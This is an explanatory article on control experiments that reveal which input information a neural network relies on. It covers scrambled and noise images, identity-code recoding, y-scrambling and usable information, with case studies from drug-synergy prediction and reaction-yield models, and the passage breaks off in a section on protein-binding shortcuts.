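# Scrambled and noise-image controls for finding out which information a neural network relies on

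## What the controls test and what each one removes

Scrambled-input and noise-image controls are experiments that help researchers find out which information in the input a neural network depends on. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples with known answers. Developers then score the network on a test set of examples they held back from training. A high score shows that the network learned some pattern linking inputs to answers, but not which one.

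*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia successfully in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from hospitals that were new to it. The network had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, a network that recognises the hospital can make a reasonably good guess without learning much about pneumonia.

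In this case, testing at another hospital revealed the problem. Researchers often lack data from a second hospital, but they can instead cover the lungs in the image, leave the token visible, and check whether the score drops. If it doesn't, the network can get that score without seeing the lungs.

### Shortcuts, reliance and control inputs

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not the evidence the task was meant to test. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a small network sorted pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout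 but no better than random guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned where the shapes were rather than what they looked like.

At least three rules solve the original task: go by outline, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training pictures marks one of these as correct. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". The metal token, for example, is a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia but good evidence for sorting scans by hospital. An experiment can measure reliance, the degree to which a given trained network's answers depend on a given kind of information. It can't establish by itself that a pattern is a shortcut, because people have to judge whether the reliance is a fault.

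Two networks trained on the same pictures may rely on different information. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in a picture.

To measure how much a network relies on a certain kind of information, an experimenter needs a control input, which lacks that information but otherwise stays as close to the real input as possible. Animal experiments use similar controls. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in wall colour, even though rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats no longer seemed able to tell the colours apart.

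Chemists and vision researchers used similar controls before deep learning. Chemists who predict a compound's activity from descriptors (numbers that summarise its structure) use a test called y-randomization or y-scrambling. They shuffle the measured activities among the compounds, rebuild the model and see how well it performs by chance. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* (2007) compared this test with a variant that replaces the descriptors with random numbers. In 1995, Malach and colleagues discovered an area of the human brain that responds more to pictures of familiar objects than to scrambled versions of them, as *The Lateral Occipital Complex shows no net response to object familiarity* recounts.

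### Fixed weights or a new network

In a test-time control, the experimenter gives control inputs to an already trained network without changing its weights. This directly tests what that network relies on, but the network never trained on such inputs and may fail only because they are unfamiliar. In a retrained control, the experimenter trains a new network from scratch on control inputs and compares it with the original. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it shows how high a network of that design can score without the missing information, rather than what the original network relies on.

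Testing the original network on altered images and training a new network on them can give opposite results. Suppose an experimenter moves every star and moon to the centre of its picture. An original network that told them apart by position should drop to guessing. A new network trained on the centred shapes could use outline or size instead, and would probably do well. An experimenter who ran only the retrained control would correctly learn that the task can be done without position, but might wrongly conclude that the original network had not relied on it.

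Retrained controls can also mislead because networks can memorise their training data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. An image network called Inception reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs and 9.78% on the test photographs, where guessing gets about 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, the figures were 100% and 85.75%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels, the networks still fitted the training labels without error. They began to converge sooner than with photographs and random labels, perhaps because noise images resemble one another less than photographs from one category do.

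To fit shuffled labels, a network must exploit "spurious signals in the input" (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021, *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*). Noise images have plenty of these signals because no two are the same. A retrained control is therefore informative only on held-out examples, since its training score would be perfect whether or not the images contained information that predicts the labels of new examples.

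A small data set can also make a model look better than it is. In *SCRAMBLE'N'GAMBLE*, Lipiński and Szurmak (2017) built equations to predict how strongly steroids bind to a protein that carries sex hormones in the blood. They fitted the equations to 21 steroids, using a search procedure that could pick up to three descriptors from a pool of 89. The best equation reached an r² of 0.811, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then repeated the whole search 300 times with random numbers in place of the descriptors. The best equation from each random run had an r² of 0.669 on average. A value 2.3 standard deviations above that average, which they treat as the 99th percentile of chance, was 0.825. The real equation scored below this, so chance could have produced a fit as good. On ten steroids from outside the training set, its r² was only 0.051.

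Shuffling the activities instead gave a lower average, 0.544. *y-Randomization and its variants in QSPR/QSAR* found the same ordering in general and attributed it to correlations among real descriptors, because overlapping descriptors offer fewer independent chances of a lucky fit than random numbers do. Two controls that both leave nothing to learn can therefore give different baseline scores, and the 2007 study recommends comparing a model with both. Many chemists still run only the shuffle. *Face reverse degree topological analysis of TP-COFs*, on a class of porous materials, reports shuffling the measured values 500 times and refitting the model after each shuffle.

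### What each control removes and keeps

**One-to-one recoding** applies to inputs that name or describe an item, such as a person or a drug. The experimenter replaces each name or description with an identity code, an arbitrary label or vector unique to that item, such as "drug 17". The same code must be used everywhere, including in the training data, or the network has no record to attach to it. The recoding removes whatever the name or description conveyed about the item, including its resemblance to other items, so two chemically similar drugs get codes no closer together than any other two. The network can still tell the items apart and learn from each one's record in the data. For example, if drug 17 worked in nine of ten training examples, the network can learn that from the code. A study of drug synergy (how well drugs work in combination) could therefore use such codes to test whether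 the network needed descriptions of the drugs.

**A row shuffle** also removes the information that identifies which item an example concerns. In a table with one example per row, the experimenter randomly reorders the entries in the input's column. Each value still appears as often as before, but the match between the input and the rest of the row is gone. Y-scrambling, used in chemistry, shuffles the column of answers instead. This breaks the link between the answers and all the inputs at once but keeps the inputs' relations to each other intact. Shuffling one input among several leaves the other inputs linked to the answer.

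**Patch scrambling** cuts a picture into tiles and rearranges them. This destroys the overall layout but keeps whatever fits inside a tile, such as colour, texture and small parts, so smaller tiles destroy more. The smallest possible tile is a single pixel. Zhang and colleagues shuffled pixels in two ways, both of which make pictures unrecognisable to the eye. They either applied one random rearrangement to every picture in the training and test sets, or drew a new rearrangement for each picture. The fixed rearrangement loses no information in principle, since anyone who knew it could put the pixels back. A new rearrangement for each picture preserves only how much of each colour the picture contained.

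A scrambled picture that nobody can recognise may still carry plenty of information about its category. Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, used a different method, phase scrambling, on pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. A picture is mathematically a sum of wave patterns of different widths and directions. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of each wave and randomises where its crests fall, either across the whole picture or separately within each square of an 8 by 8 grid. People named 98.4% of the intact pictures correctly, 6.9% of those scrambled square by square, and 0.8% of those scrambled as a whole. Yet brain scans of a second group showed distinct patterns of response to the different categories even when the pictures were scrambled. The similarities and differences among the patterns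 for the five categories correlated with those for intact pictures at 0.88 after square-by-square scrambling and 0.53 after whole-picture scrambling. A neural network may well be able to respond differently to scrambled shoes and scrambled houses too, so whether people can recognise a picture is a poor test of whether a control has removed a kind of information.

**A noise input** is an array of random values with the same size and format as the real input. It removes all the objects, layout and textures, but the network still receives an input. If the network reads a picture and a question as one sequence, the sequence stays the same length and every word keeps its position.

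**A blank input** is a constant, such as a black image. Like noise, it keeps the input format, but it is identical for every example. A network trained on blanks therefore cannot use the images to memorise individual examples, and can at best learn how frequent each answer is. Results are harder to interpret when the weights are fixed, because black photographs exist and the network may have learned to associate darkness with some answers more than others.

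The **no input** control leaves out the picture or text altogether. This also removes the input's format, so the network may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Many networks cannot run this way, since an ordinary image classifier expects a full grid of pixels. When a network can, its score is one estimate of the prior-only baseline, the score reachable from answer frequencies or the rest of the prompt. That baseline can be high. Geirhos and colleagues mention networks that produce a plausible caption for an image without using the image.

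**A swap** replaces the real input with a real input from another example. The network still gets an ordinary photograph, with objects, textures and a sensible layout, so a swap stays closer to the training data than any other control on this list. Unlike a blank image, a swapped picture can point to the wrong answer, so the score depends on how the experimenter chooses the replacement. Suppose a task has two equally common answers, and a network answers perfectly using only the picture. If the experimenter draws the replacement at random, it has the right answer half the time, and the network scores 50%. If the experimenter always picks a replacement with the opposite answer, the same network scores zero. A network that ignores the picture keeps its original score in both cases.

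### Noise matched to a picture

Random values can differ from a photograph in crude ways, for example by being much brighter, and a network might react to the brightness. Experimenters therefore often match the noise to the picture. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a recipe in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, where they wanted to know whether the picture influences the early stages at which a vision-and-language model processes text in languages other than English. A colour picture has three channels (red, green and blue), each a grid of numbers H pixels high and W pixels wide. For each channel c of a picture I:

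1. Compute the mean, μ_c = (1/HW) Σ I_c(x, y), summing over all pixel positions (x, y).
2. Compute the standard deviation σ_c of the same values.
3. Fill a new grid by drawing each pixel independently from a normal distribution with mean μ_c and variance σ_c².

A matched noise image is the same size as the original, so the model cuts it into the same number of patches in the same places. On average, it also has the same brightness and contrast in each channel. It has none of the original's outlines, textures or scene. Its neighbouring pixels also don't tend to be alike, as they do in every photograph, so matched noise is still a very unusual image.

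Du and colleagues say that the noise substantially reduces the recognisable content, but they do not assume that it eliminates every signal a model could decode. The noise is generated with the mean of each channel in the picture, and a network can recover that mean by averaging the pixels. In a 336 by 336 pixel picture, the average misses the original mean by only about σ_c/336. A snowfield therefore turns into bright noise and a night street into dark noise, so matched noise may preserve most of the evidence a model needs to tell day from night.

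Zhang and colleagues matched their noise to the mean and variance of the whole data set instead. Every noise image then comes from the same distribution, so it carries no information about the individual photograph. However, the noise matches each photograph less closely, so a fall in the score could be partly due to the change in brightness. Matching to the whole data set is better if brightness and colour could plausibly give the answer away, and matching to each photograph is better if they couldn't.

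### Four people and one bit

A small example can show exactly how much a control removes. Four people, A to D, appear equally often in a data set. The label is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of a label Y is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible labels. Here both labels have probability ½, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Write X for the person's identity. Anyone who knows the identity knows the label, so the uncertainty that remains, H(Y|X), is 0. The difference is the mutual information between identity and label:

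I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If we recode the people one to one, so that A becomes 7, B becomes 3, C becomes 9 and D becomes 1, codes 7 and 3 always go with label 1, and codes 9 and 1 with label 0. The remaining uncertainty is still 0 and the code still carries 1 bit. No one-to-one recoding can change this, because mutual information depends on which inputs go with which labels, not on what the inputs look like.

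After a row shuffle, the name in each row is random. The label is 1 with probability ½ whatever the name, so H(Y|X) = 1 and the mutual information is 0 bits. These values describe the long run. In a table with only four rows, each shuffled name would still appear beside exactly one label, and a network could memorise the table without a mistake. On fresh rows it would do no better than chance on average, which is what Zhang and colleagues found at a larger scale.

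Then a fifth person arrives. E has the code 5, which appeared nowhere in training, and nothing connects it to either label. A description of E might do better. Say the label records whether someone needs reading glasses, and the descriptions give ages: A is 68, B is 71, C is 24 and D is 30. If E is 66, a network that learned from descriptions has grounds for answering 1. (It might also have latched onto something else that A and B share, since four people are easy to separate in many ways.)

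So a test on A to D cannot distinguish a network that learned about age from one that memorized four codes. If a network trained on codes does as well on that test as a network trained on descriptions, the descriptions were unnecessary for it. The second network may still have used them, which a test-time control can check. Finding out whether descriptions help with new people requires a test set that includes people who were not in the training data.

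### Information that a network can use

Mutual information is awkward for this kind of work because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. With unlimited computation one could decrypt them, so in Shannon's theory the encrypted text carries exactly as much information about any label as the plain text, but a program for analysing language will get next to nothing from it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a milder case, in which a network's internal representation can hold a lot of information about the answer in a form too convoluted for a simple predictor to extract.

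Suppose the predictor for the four people can only treat each code as a number and give one probability for codes below a single cut-off and another for codes above it. If A to D are coded 1, 2, 3, 4, a cut-off between 2 and 3 separates the labels perfectly, and the predictor gets the whole bit. If they are coded 7, 3, 9, 1, their numerical order is D, B, A, C, and their labels run 0, 1, 1, 0, which no single cut-off can separate. The best one splits off D and leaves three people, two of whom have label 1. The remaining uncertainty is 0 for D and 0.918 bits for each of the others, which averages to 0.69 bits. The predictor therefore gets about 0.31 bits, although the code still contains the whole bit.

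Experimenters usually give each item its own slot in a vector, with a 1 in that slot and zeros elsewhere, so that the codes have no accidental order. Even then, recoding can make learning harder. A network given descriptions can apply what it learns about one 70-year-old to the next, but a network given codes has to learn each person separately, and ten thousand people may be too many to learn from two examples each. A fixed rearrangement of pixels can also make learning harder, because it keeps every bit but breaks up the neighbourhoods of pixels that a convolutional network's small filters work on. So a drop in the score after such a change need not mean that the control removed information in Shannon's sense.

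Xu and colleagues define a quantity that allows for this, called usable information or V-information:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

X is the input and Y the label, as before. V is the predictive family, the set of predictors on offer, for example every network that one could get by setting the weights of a given design. The symbol ∅ stands for a null input, which carries no information about Y. Each predictor f in V takes an input x, or ∅, and returns a probability for every possible label, written f[x](y) for label y. The two terms are

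H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y|∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

where E is the average over the data and "inf" the lowest value that any predictor in the family can reach or approach. The quantity −log₂ f[x](y) is a penalty. It is 0 if the predictor gave the true label probability 1, it is 1 bit at probability ½ and 2 bits at ¼, and it grows without limit as the probability goes to zero. Usable information is thus the amount by which the input lowers the best achievable average penalty.

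The definition requires that V include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative, and it is zero when input and label are independent, as they are after a row shuffle. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Processing X can never increase its Shannon information about Y, but it can increase its usable information, as decryption does. An altered input can therefore score higher than the original in a control if the alteration makes the answer easier to extract.

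A blank-input baseline estimates the first term, H_V(Y|∅). A predictor that always gets the same blank must always return the same probabilities, and it gets the lowest average penalty by returning the label frequencies. For the four people, those are ½ and ½, with a penalty of 1 bit. To apply this to text, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model on the real inputs and a second on the same labels with an empty string in place of every input. They compute each model's average penalty on held-out examples and subtract the first model's from the second's.

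Training a second model on blanks takes more compute than feeding blanks to the first, but it is necessary because the first model's weights suit real inputs, and it may produce anything on a blank. Suppose the first model answers 0 with probability 0.99 whenever it gets a black image. The penalty is 6.64 bits on the half of the examples with label 1 and 0.01 on the other half, for an average of 3.3. Subtracting the penalty on real inputs, which is 0 here, would credit the input with 3.3 bits about a label that contains only 1 bit. In the long run, the average penalty from feeding blanks to the first model can't be lower than the true H_V(Y|∅), so any error overstates how much information the input provides. Training on noise should give the same first term as training on blanks, provided the noise carries no information about the label. With limited data, the result tends to be worse because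 the network can memorise noise.

Ethayarajh and colleagues applied several controls to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or neither. For pairs labelled as entailment, the language model BERT got an average of 1.188 bits of information about the label from the intact text. It got 1.130 bits with the words in random order, so word order added little that BERT could use. The premise alone gave 0.032 bits. The hypothesis alone gave 0.573, nearly half the total, although judging whether one sentence follows from another requires reading both. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left traces of the intended label in their wording, and the hypothesis-only control measures how much information this shortcut gives BERT.

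Where a network receives several inputs, a question and a picture for example, the baseline has to keep the ones that are not under test. Ethayarajh and colleagues use a conditional version for this, due to Hewitt and colleagues:

I_V(X→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B ∪ {X})

B stands for the inputs that stay in place. If B is the question and X the picture, the first term is the penalty of a network trained on the questions alone, which is the prior-only baseline in bits. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried the formula on a hate speech detection data set. A list of 50 potentially offensive words alone provided 0.490 bits about the label, compared with 0.724 for the full text. When the overall sentiment of the post was already given, the same words still added 0.482 bits, so almost none of their predictive power came from sentiment.

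## Replacing descriptions with arbitrary identity codes

A network that receives descriptions can learn what they mean, or it can treat each one as a name and learn the record of the item it refers to. Identity codes allow only the second, so retraining a network on codes shows how well it can perform using names and records alone.

One detailed example comes from research on cancer drugs. Some pairs of these drugs are synergistic, meaning that their combined effect is greater than their separate effects would suggest. There are far too many pairs to test in the laboratory, so researchers train networks to predict synergy scores. Each example is a triplet of two drugs and a cell line, which is a population of cancer cells that laboratories keep growing. The network receives a description of each drug, usually of its chemical structure, and the cell line's gene expression profile, which records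 how active each of many genes is. Developers supply this information because they expect the network to learn which kinds of molecule work together in which kinds of cell.

*Unveiling the True Impact of Drug and Cell Line Representations*, a master's thesis by Çandır Soydemir (2024), tested this expectation. It began as an attempt to improve one such network, MatchMaker, by giving it richer descriptions. On new drug pairs, MatchMaker's error was 99.4 with its usual chemical descriptors, 98.2 and 99.5 with descriptions from two language models trained on chemical notation, and 100.2 with added information about biological pathways. With arbitrary codes for every drug and cell line, the error was 101.4.

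### Running the control

Çandır, Kuru and colleagues (2026), in *One-hot news*, extended the test to five published networks. Their procedure has five steps:

1. List every drug in the training and test sets together, and give each a one-hot code, the kind of vector in which every item has its own slot. Do the same for the cell lines. (A fixed random vector for each item also works.)
2. Put the codes in place of the descriptions in every example.
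3. Keep the examples, the split into training and test data, and the training settings.
4. Train one network on descriptions and another on codes, both from scratch.
5. Score both on the same test examples and compute the deviation, 100 × (y_codes − y_descriptions) / y_descriptions, where y is the score.

The fourth step is easy to skimp on. In the thesis, Çandır Soydemir ran out of memory when retraining one network on its original descriptions and hit incompatible software with another, so used the published scores for both. The 2026 paper trained both versions of all five networks. Some deviations changed by several percentage points between the two reports (DeepSynergy's went from −4.93% to −0.91%), so a gap of a few percent in either direction is weak evidence.

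The developers chose the training settings to suit descriptions, so keeping those settings puts the codes at a disadvantage. If the codes perform as well as the descriptions, that is therefore stronger evidence that the network doesn't rely on the descriptions' content than a worse result would be that it does.

The network is harder to keep the same. DeepSynergy takes 12,758 input numbers per triplet with descriptions and 115 with codes, so its first layer shrinks to about a hundredth of its size. Two of the other networks, JointSyn and DeepDDS, have a component that processes each drug as a graph of atoms and bonds. The codes don't describe atoms or bonds, so Çandır and colleagues removed that component from the versions they trained on codes.

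### Five networks without chemistry or biology

| Network | Description of each drug | Drugs; cell lines | Test examples | Change with codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchMaker | 367 chemical descriptors | 3,057; 162 | new drug pairs | error +3.11% |
| DeepSynergy | 4,387 structural and physical features | 38; 39 | new drug pairs | error −0.91% |
| MARSY | changes in gene activity after treatment | 670; 75 | new drug pairs | error −6.4% |
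| JointSyn | molecular graph and structural features | 38; 34 | random triplets | error +0.59% |
| DeepDDS | molecular graph | 36; 31 | random triplets | AUC +1.08% |

The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and measured synergy. DeepDDS only sorts triplets into synergistic and antagonistic, so its score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random synergistic triplet above a random antagonistic one. By these measures, codes did slightly worse in two networks and slightly better in three.

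Çandır and colleagues also tried predicting with simple averages from the training data, such as the mean score of the drug pair or the cell line. On new drug pairs and similarly easy tests, the best of these averages fell 38% to 141% short of the networks trained on descriptions. The networks had therefore learned something that a simple average misses, and they could learn it from identity codes.

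Networks do not always perform as well with identity codes as with descriptions. In 2018, *Predicting tumor cell line response to drug pairs with deep learning* reported an R² of 0.89 for a network that received drug descriptors and one-hot cell lines. R² fell to 0.13 when the drugs were one-hot encoded too, and it was also 0.13 when noise vectors replaced the drug descriptors. These results don't establish that the network needed chemical information. One-hot codes identify the drugs, so a network would be expected to score higher with them if the test drugs had occurred in training. The network may have failed to learn from codes under settings that suited descriptors, or the test may have made drug identity useless, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

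### Filling gaps in a table

A model given only identity codes can predict synergy well because the same drugs and cell lines appear in many combinations. A synergy data set is a table with an entry for each combination of two drugs and a cell line, and many entries are missing. Predicting a new pair of familiar drugs means filling in a missing entry from known ones, which doesn't require chemical information.

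Suppose that in one cell line, each drug adds a fixed amount to the score of any pair it joins. A and B together score 10, A and C score 14, and B and C score 16. Then A contributes 4, B contributes 6 and C contributes 10. If A and D score 7, D contributes 3, so B and D should score 9, and C and D should score 13. These predictions require only the letters and the measured scores, but the same method can't predict scores for a drug E that nobody has measured.

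Real scores don't add up so neatly, and a network can learn more complicated patterns, for example that two drugs have behaved alike in thirty cell lines and will probably do so in the next. Still, the simple version seems to explain much of the networks' performance. In *SynVerse*, Tasnina, Haghani and Murali (2025) trained networks of several designs on altered synergy data and tested them on real data. In one alteration, they shuffled which drugs were partners but preserved each drug's total of positive and negative scores within each cell line. The networks kept 85% to 99% of their original correlation with the true scores. When they preserved only each drug's number of partners, or shuffled the scores among the pairs, the networks kept 20% to 65%. Most of the performance therefore came from how synergistic each drug tends to be, whatever its partner.

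Majha et al. (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *On Modelability and Generalizability* by varying attributes of the data. The attribute that most affected model performance was how uniform each drug's labels were. If a drug has nearly the same label with every partner, a model can predict most of those labels from the drug's identity alone.

A description can also serve as an identifier. DeepSynergy's data set describes each of its 38 drugs with 4,387 features, many more than are needed to tell the drugs apart. A network can learn the results recorded for each set of features just as it would learn those recorded for an arbitrary code.

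Simple counts don't capture the effect of repetition, though. Çandır and colleagues found that how often a triplet's drugs and cell line had occurred in training explained at most 1% of the variation in MatchMaker's squared error.

### New pairs, new cell lines and new drugs

If gap-filling explains the tie, descriptions should start to matter once the test includes items that the network has never encountered. How the experimenter splits the data determines whether it does. In a random split, a test triplet is new only as a combination, and even the same two drugs may have occurred together in another cell line. Stricter splits hold out whole drug pairs, cell lines or drugs. Çandır and colleagues ran MatchMaker on four of these, using the DrugComb data set:

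| New in the test set | Error, descriptions | Error, codes | Correlation, descriptions | Correlation, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug pair | 97.23 | 100.25 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| The cell line | 161.68 | 158.11 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| At least one drug | 199.22 | 202.16 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Both drugs | 237.42 | 223.57 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The codes play a different role in the lower three rows, because a new drug's code never occurred in training and the network has to rely on the rest of the triplet. Its score with codes is therefore roughly a prior-only baseline, and any advantage of descriptions over codes measures how much of what the network learned from descriptions carries over to new items.

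For new cell lines, the activity of 972 genes helped no more than a code the network had never trained on. With one new drug, descriptions gave a higher correlation than codes, 0.39 against 0.33. That gap is several times the reported uncertainty of 0.009, so the chemical descriptors helped a little. When both drugs were new, neither network predicted well. The network given codes had lower error but also lower correlation, possibly because predictions near the average can keep squared error low even if they barely distinguish one pair from another.

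About two-thirds of the drugs in DrugComb appear in only one or two combinations, while others appear in more than ten thousand. Because of this imbalance, Çandır and colleagues repeated the tests on NCI-ALMANAC, where every drug appears in at least 4,000 combinations. The codes were still competitive, so the imbalance evidently doesn't explain their performance. For new pairs, the correlation was 0.57 with descriptions and 0.54 with codes. The corresponding figures were 0.57 and 0.57 for new cell lines, 0.26 and 0.24 with one new drug, and 0.16 and 0.09 with two.

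A test on familiar drugs can even make a useful description look harmful. In the thesis, Çandır Soydemir added each drug's mechanism of action, the way it acts on the body, to MatchMaker's descriptors. On new pairs of familiar drugs, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.72. On pairs with one new drug, it rose from 0.29 to 0.44, a bigger gain than chemical descriptors gave over codes. Yet most methods still rely on random splits or lack a comparison with stricter ones, according to *Predicting drug synergy under realistic scenarios*.

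Tasnina and colleagues found the same weakness in their own networks. The networks given a drug's structure in some form had median correlations between 0.08 and 0.21 on new drugs, and on new cell lines none significantly outperformed identity codes. But the gene expression data covered only 15 cell lines. With up to 20,068 genes to choose from, a network can find many patterns that fit those 15 but fail on new ones, so the poor result doesn't prove that gene expression is irrelevant to synergy.

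### Artificial drugs with known features

With real drugs, nobody knows which features a network ought to use. Çandır and colleagues therefore made up drugs and cell lines, each with 100 random features, of which 20 affected the synergy score. The score was a weighted sum plus noise:

y = w_d · x₁ + w_d · x₂ + 2 w_c · x_c + ε

Here x₁ and x₂ are the features of the two drugs, and x_c are the features of the cell line. The weights w_d and w_c are zero for the 80 irrelevant features, and ε is the noise.

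The researchers built two data sets. One contained every pair of 50 drugs in each of 50 cell lines, 61,250 triplets in all. The other had 24,500 triplets in which no drug or cell line occurred twice. They trained a linear model on each and took the 20 features with the largest coefficients. They then compared these with the true 20 using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and 20 features picked at random would score about 0.11.

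Without repeats, the model found exactly the right features for drugs and cell lines in every run, giving an index of 1.00. With repeats, the result depended on the split and on the strength of a penalty on using many features. On new pairs, the correlation with the true scores was 1.00 at every strength, but under the weakest penalty the index was only 0.43, meaning 12 of the 20 features were right. A model can therefore predict perfectly while putting much of its weight on features that have no effect. When the test drugs were new, the index for drug features was between 0.33 and 0.43.

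In a second experiment, a fixed neural network generated the scores, and a second network was trained to predict them. For the scores, 50 of each drug's 150 features and 50 of each cell line's 200 mattered. The index ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 without repeats and from 0.16 to 0.43 with them. Random picks would score about 0.20 for drugs and 0.14 for cell lines, so in some runs with repeats, the trained network's most important drug features matched the true ones no better than chance.

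Çandır and colleagues conclude that repetition pushes models towards the shortcut, but their data set with repeats also has far fewer different drugs, 50 compared with 49,000 in the one without. With 100 weights per drug and only 50 drugs to fit, a linear model has infinitely many equally good solutions, most of which give weight to irrelevant features. The researchers showed that a tenth of the training data was enough to find the right features without repeats, but that tenth still includes thousands of drugs. The shortage of different drugs may therefore matter as much as the repetition. Either way, measuring the same 38 drugs in more combinations would do little to help a network learn chemistry, while measuring more drugs might help a lot.

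### Shuffling real descriptions

Çandır and colleagues also retrained the networks on real descriptions that they had shuffled. An experimenter can shuffle them in two ways. Shuffling once per drug might give aspirin ibuprofen's descriptors in every example, which is a one-to-one recoding. Shuffling anew for each example gives aspirin different descriptors each time, as in a row shuffle. A network that uses descriptions as names should still perform well with the first kind of shuffle but not with the second.

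Çandır and colleagues write that they permuted the entries "across samples", which could mean that they shuffled the descriptions once per drug or separately for every example. The results suggest a shuffle per drug, because networks given shuffled descriptions did about as well as those given codes, or a little worse. If every example had received the descriptors of random drugs and a random cell line, the networks could have done no better than predict the overall average each time, and they would have done much worse than those given codes.

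Tasnina and colleagues gave each drug the features of another, kept the assignment fixed, and retrained the networks, using ten different shuffles for each type of feature. None of the results differed significantly from those with the original features (the smallest p-value was 0.73). This control is tighter than one-hot codes because the altered inputs have the same format as the real ones, so a network that processes molecular graphs can receive the wrong molecule's graph without being modified. That removes the main worry about the results for JointSyn and DeepDDS, which lost their graph components along with the descriptions.

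The same study also shows how changing the network together with the input can affect the result. Tasnina and colleagues compared MARSY's published results with those of a simpler network that received codes. The correlations were close, 0.84 and 0.81, but the simpler network was about 22% worse on squared error. Çandır and colleagues kept MARSY's design and found that codes performed 6.4% better. The two comparisons may differ in other ways, such as the synergy score, but the network's design could well explain a gap that a reader might otherwise attribute to biology.

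### The dispute over reaction yields

Chemists had argued about the same control in 2018. That year, Ahneman and colleagues published a model in *Science* that predicted the yield of a reaction joining carbon to nitrogen, meaning the percentage of the theoretically possible product that is actually obtained. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It described each compound using properties from quantum-chemical calculations. The data set covered 3,955 reactions, nearly every combination of 15 aryl halides (the starting compounds), 22 additives, four ligands and three bases. If these reactions are split at random, every compound in the test set is likely to appear many times in the training set.

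Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser replaced the chemical properties with random numbers and trained the model again. In a comment in *Science*, they argued that the original experiments could not distinguish between a model that had learned from chemistry and one trained on random features. The original team replied that the experiments could distinguish them, because the chemical model did significantly better on reactions outside the range of its training data. In *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, Chuang and Keiser argued more generally that learning algorithms readily exploit experimental artefacts, so researchers should design demanding controls to rule this out, as they would at the laboratory bench.

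Later work on the same reactions bears out both sides. Sato, Asahara and Miyao (2024), in *Chemical Graph-Based Transformer Models for Yield Prediction*, trained random forests on one-hot codes and on random vectors, and set the results beside the published ones for quantum-chemical properties. The figures are R² values:

| Test | Quantum-chemical properties | Random vectors | One-hot codes |
|---|---|---|---|
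| Random split, 70% for training | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Random split, 10% for training | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Random split, 2.5% for training | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| New additives, first set | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| New additives, second set | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| New additives, third set | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| New additives, fourth set | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Sato and colleagues caution that the published values may not be directly comparable with theirs, so small differences mean little. Random vectors did as well as the chemical properties on the usual random split, as Chuang and Keiser had argued. The properties did better when the model had only about a hundred reactions to learn from, presumably because a model given codes has to learn about each compound separately. They also did better on three of the four sets of new additives, which supports the original team.

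Random vectors still reached 0.82 on one of those sets, although a random vector contains no information about a new additive. The other three components of each reaction had appeared in the training data, and much of the yield must depend on them. To remove that advantage, Sato and colleagues held out a ligand, three aryl halides and five additives at once. Both kinds of code then failed completely. The best network given chemical structures made useful predictions on some of these tests, but far from all.

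A random forest on codes and a neural network on structures differ in both model and input, so the fairest comparison in the study is between two versions of one network. Sato and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, once with vectors that describe each atom's surroundings and once with random vectors. The transformer did need the chemical information. Its scores on the four sets of new additives fell from 0.91, 0.91, 0.64 and 0.44 with the descriptions to 0.56, 0.61, 0.21 and 0.29 with the random vectors.

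### Popular proteins and near-duplicates

Networks that predict whether two proteins bind can take a shortcut by learning which proteins usually bind in the training data. Some proteins have many recorded partners, partly because biologists have studied them more. If a protein appears in 200 pairs that bind and five that don't, a network given only its identity code can learn that "yes" is a good guess for any new pair that includes it.

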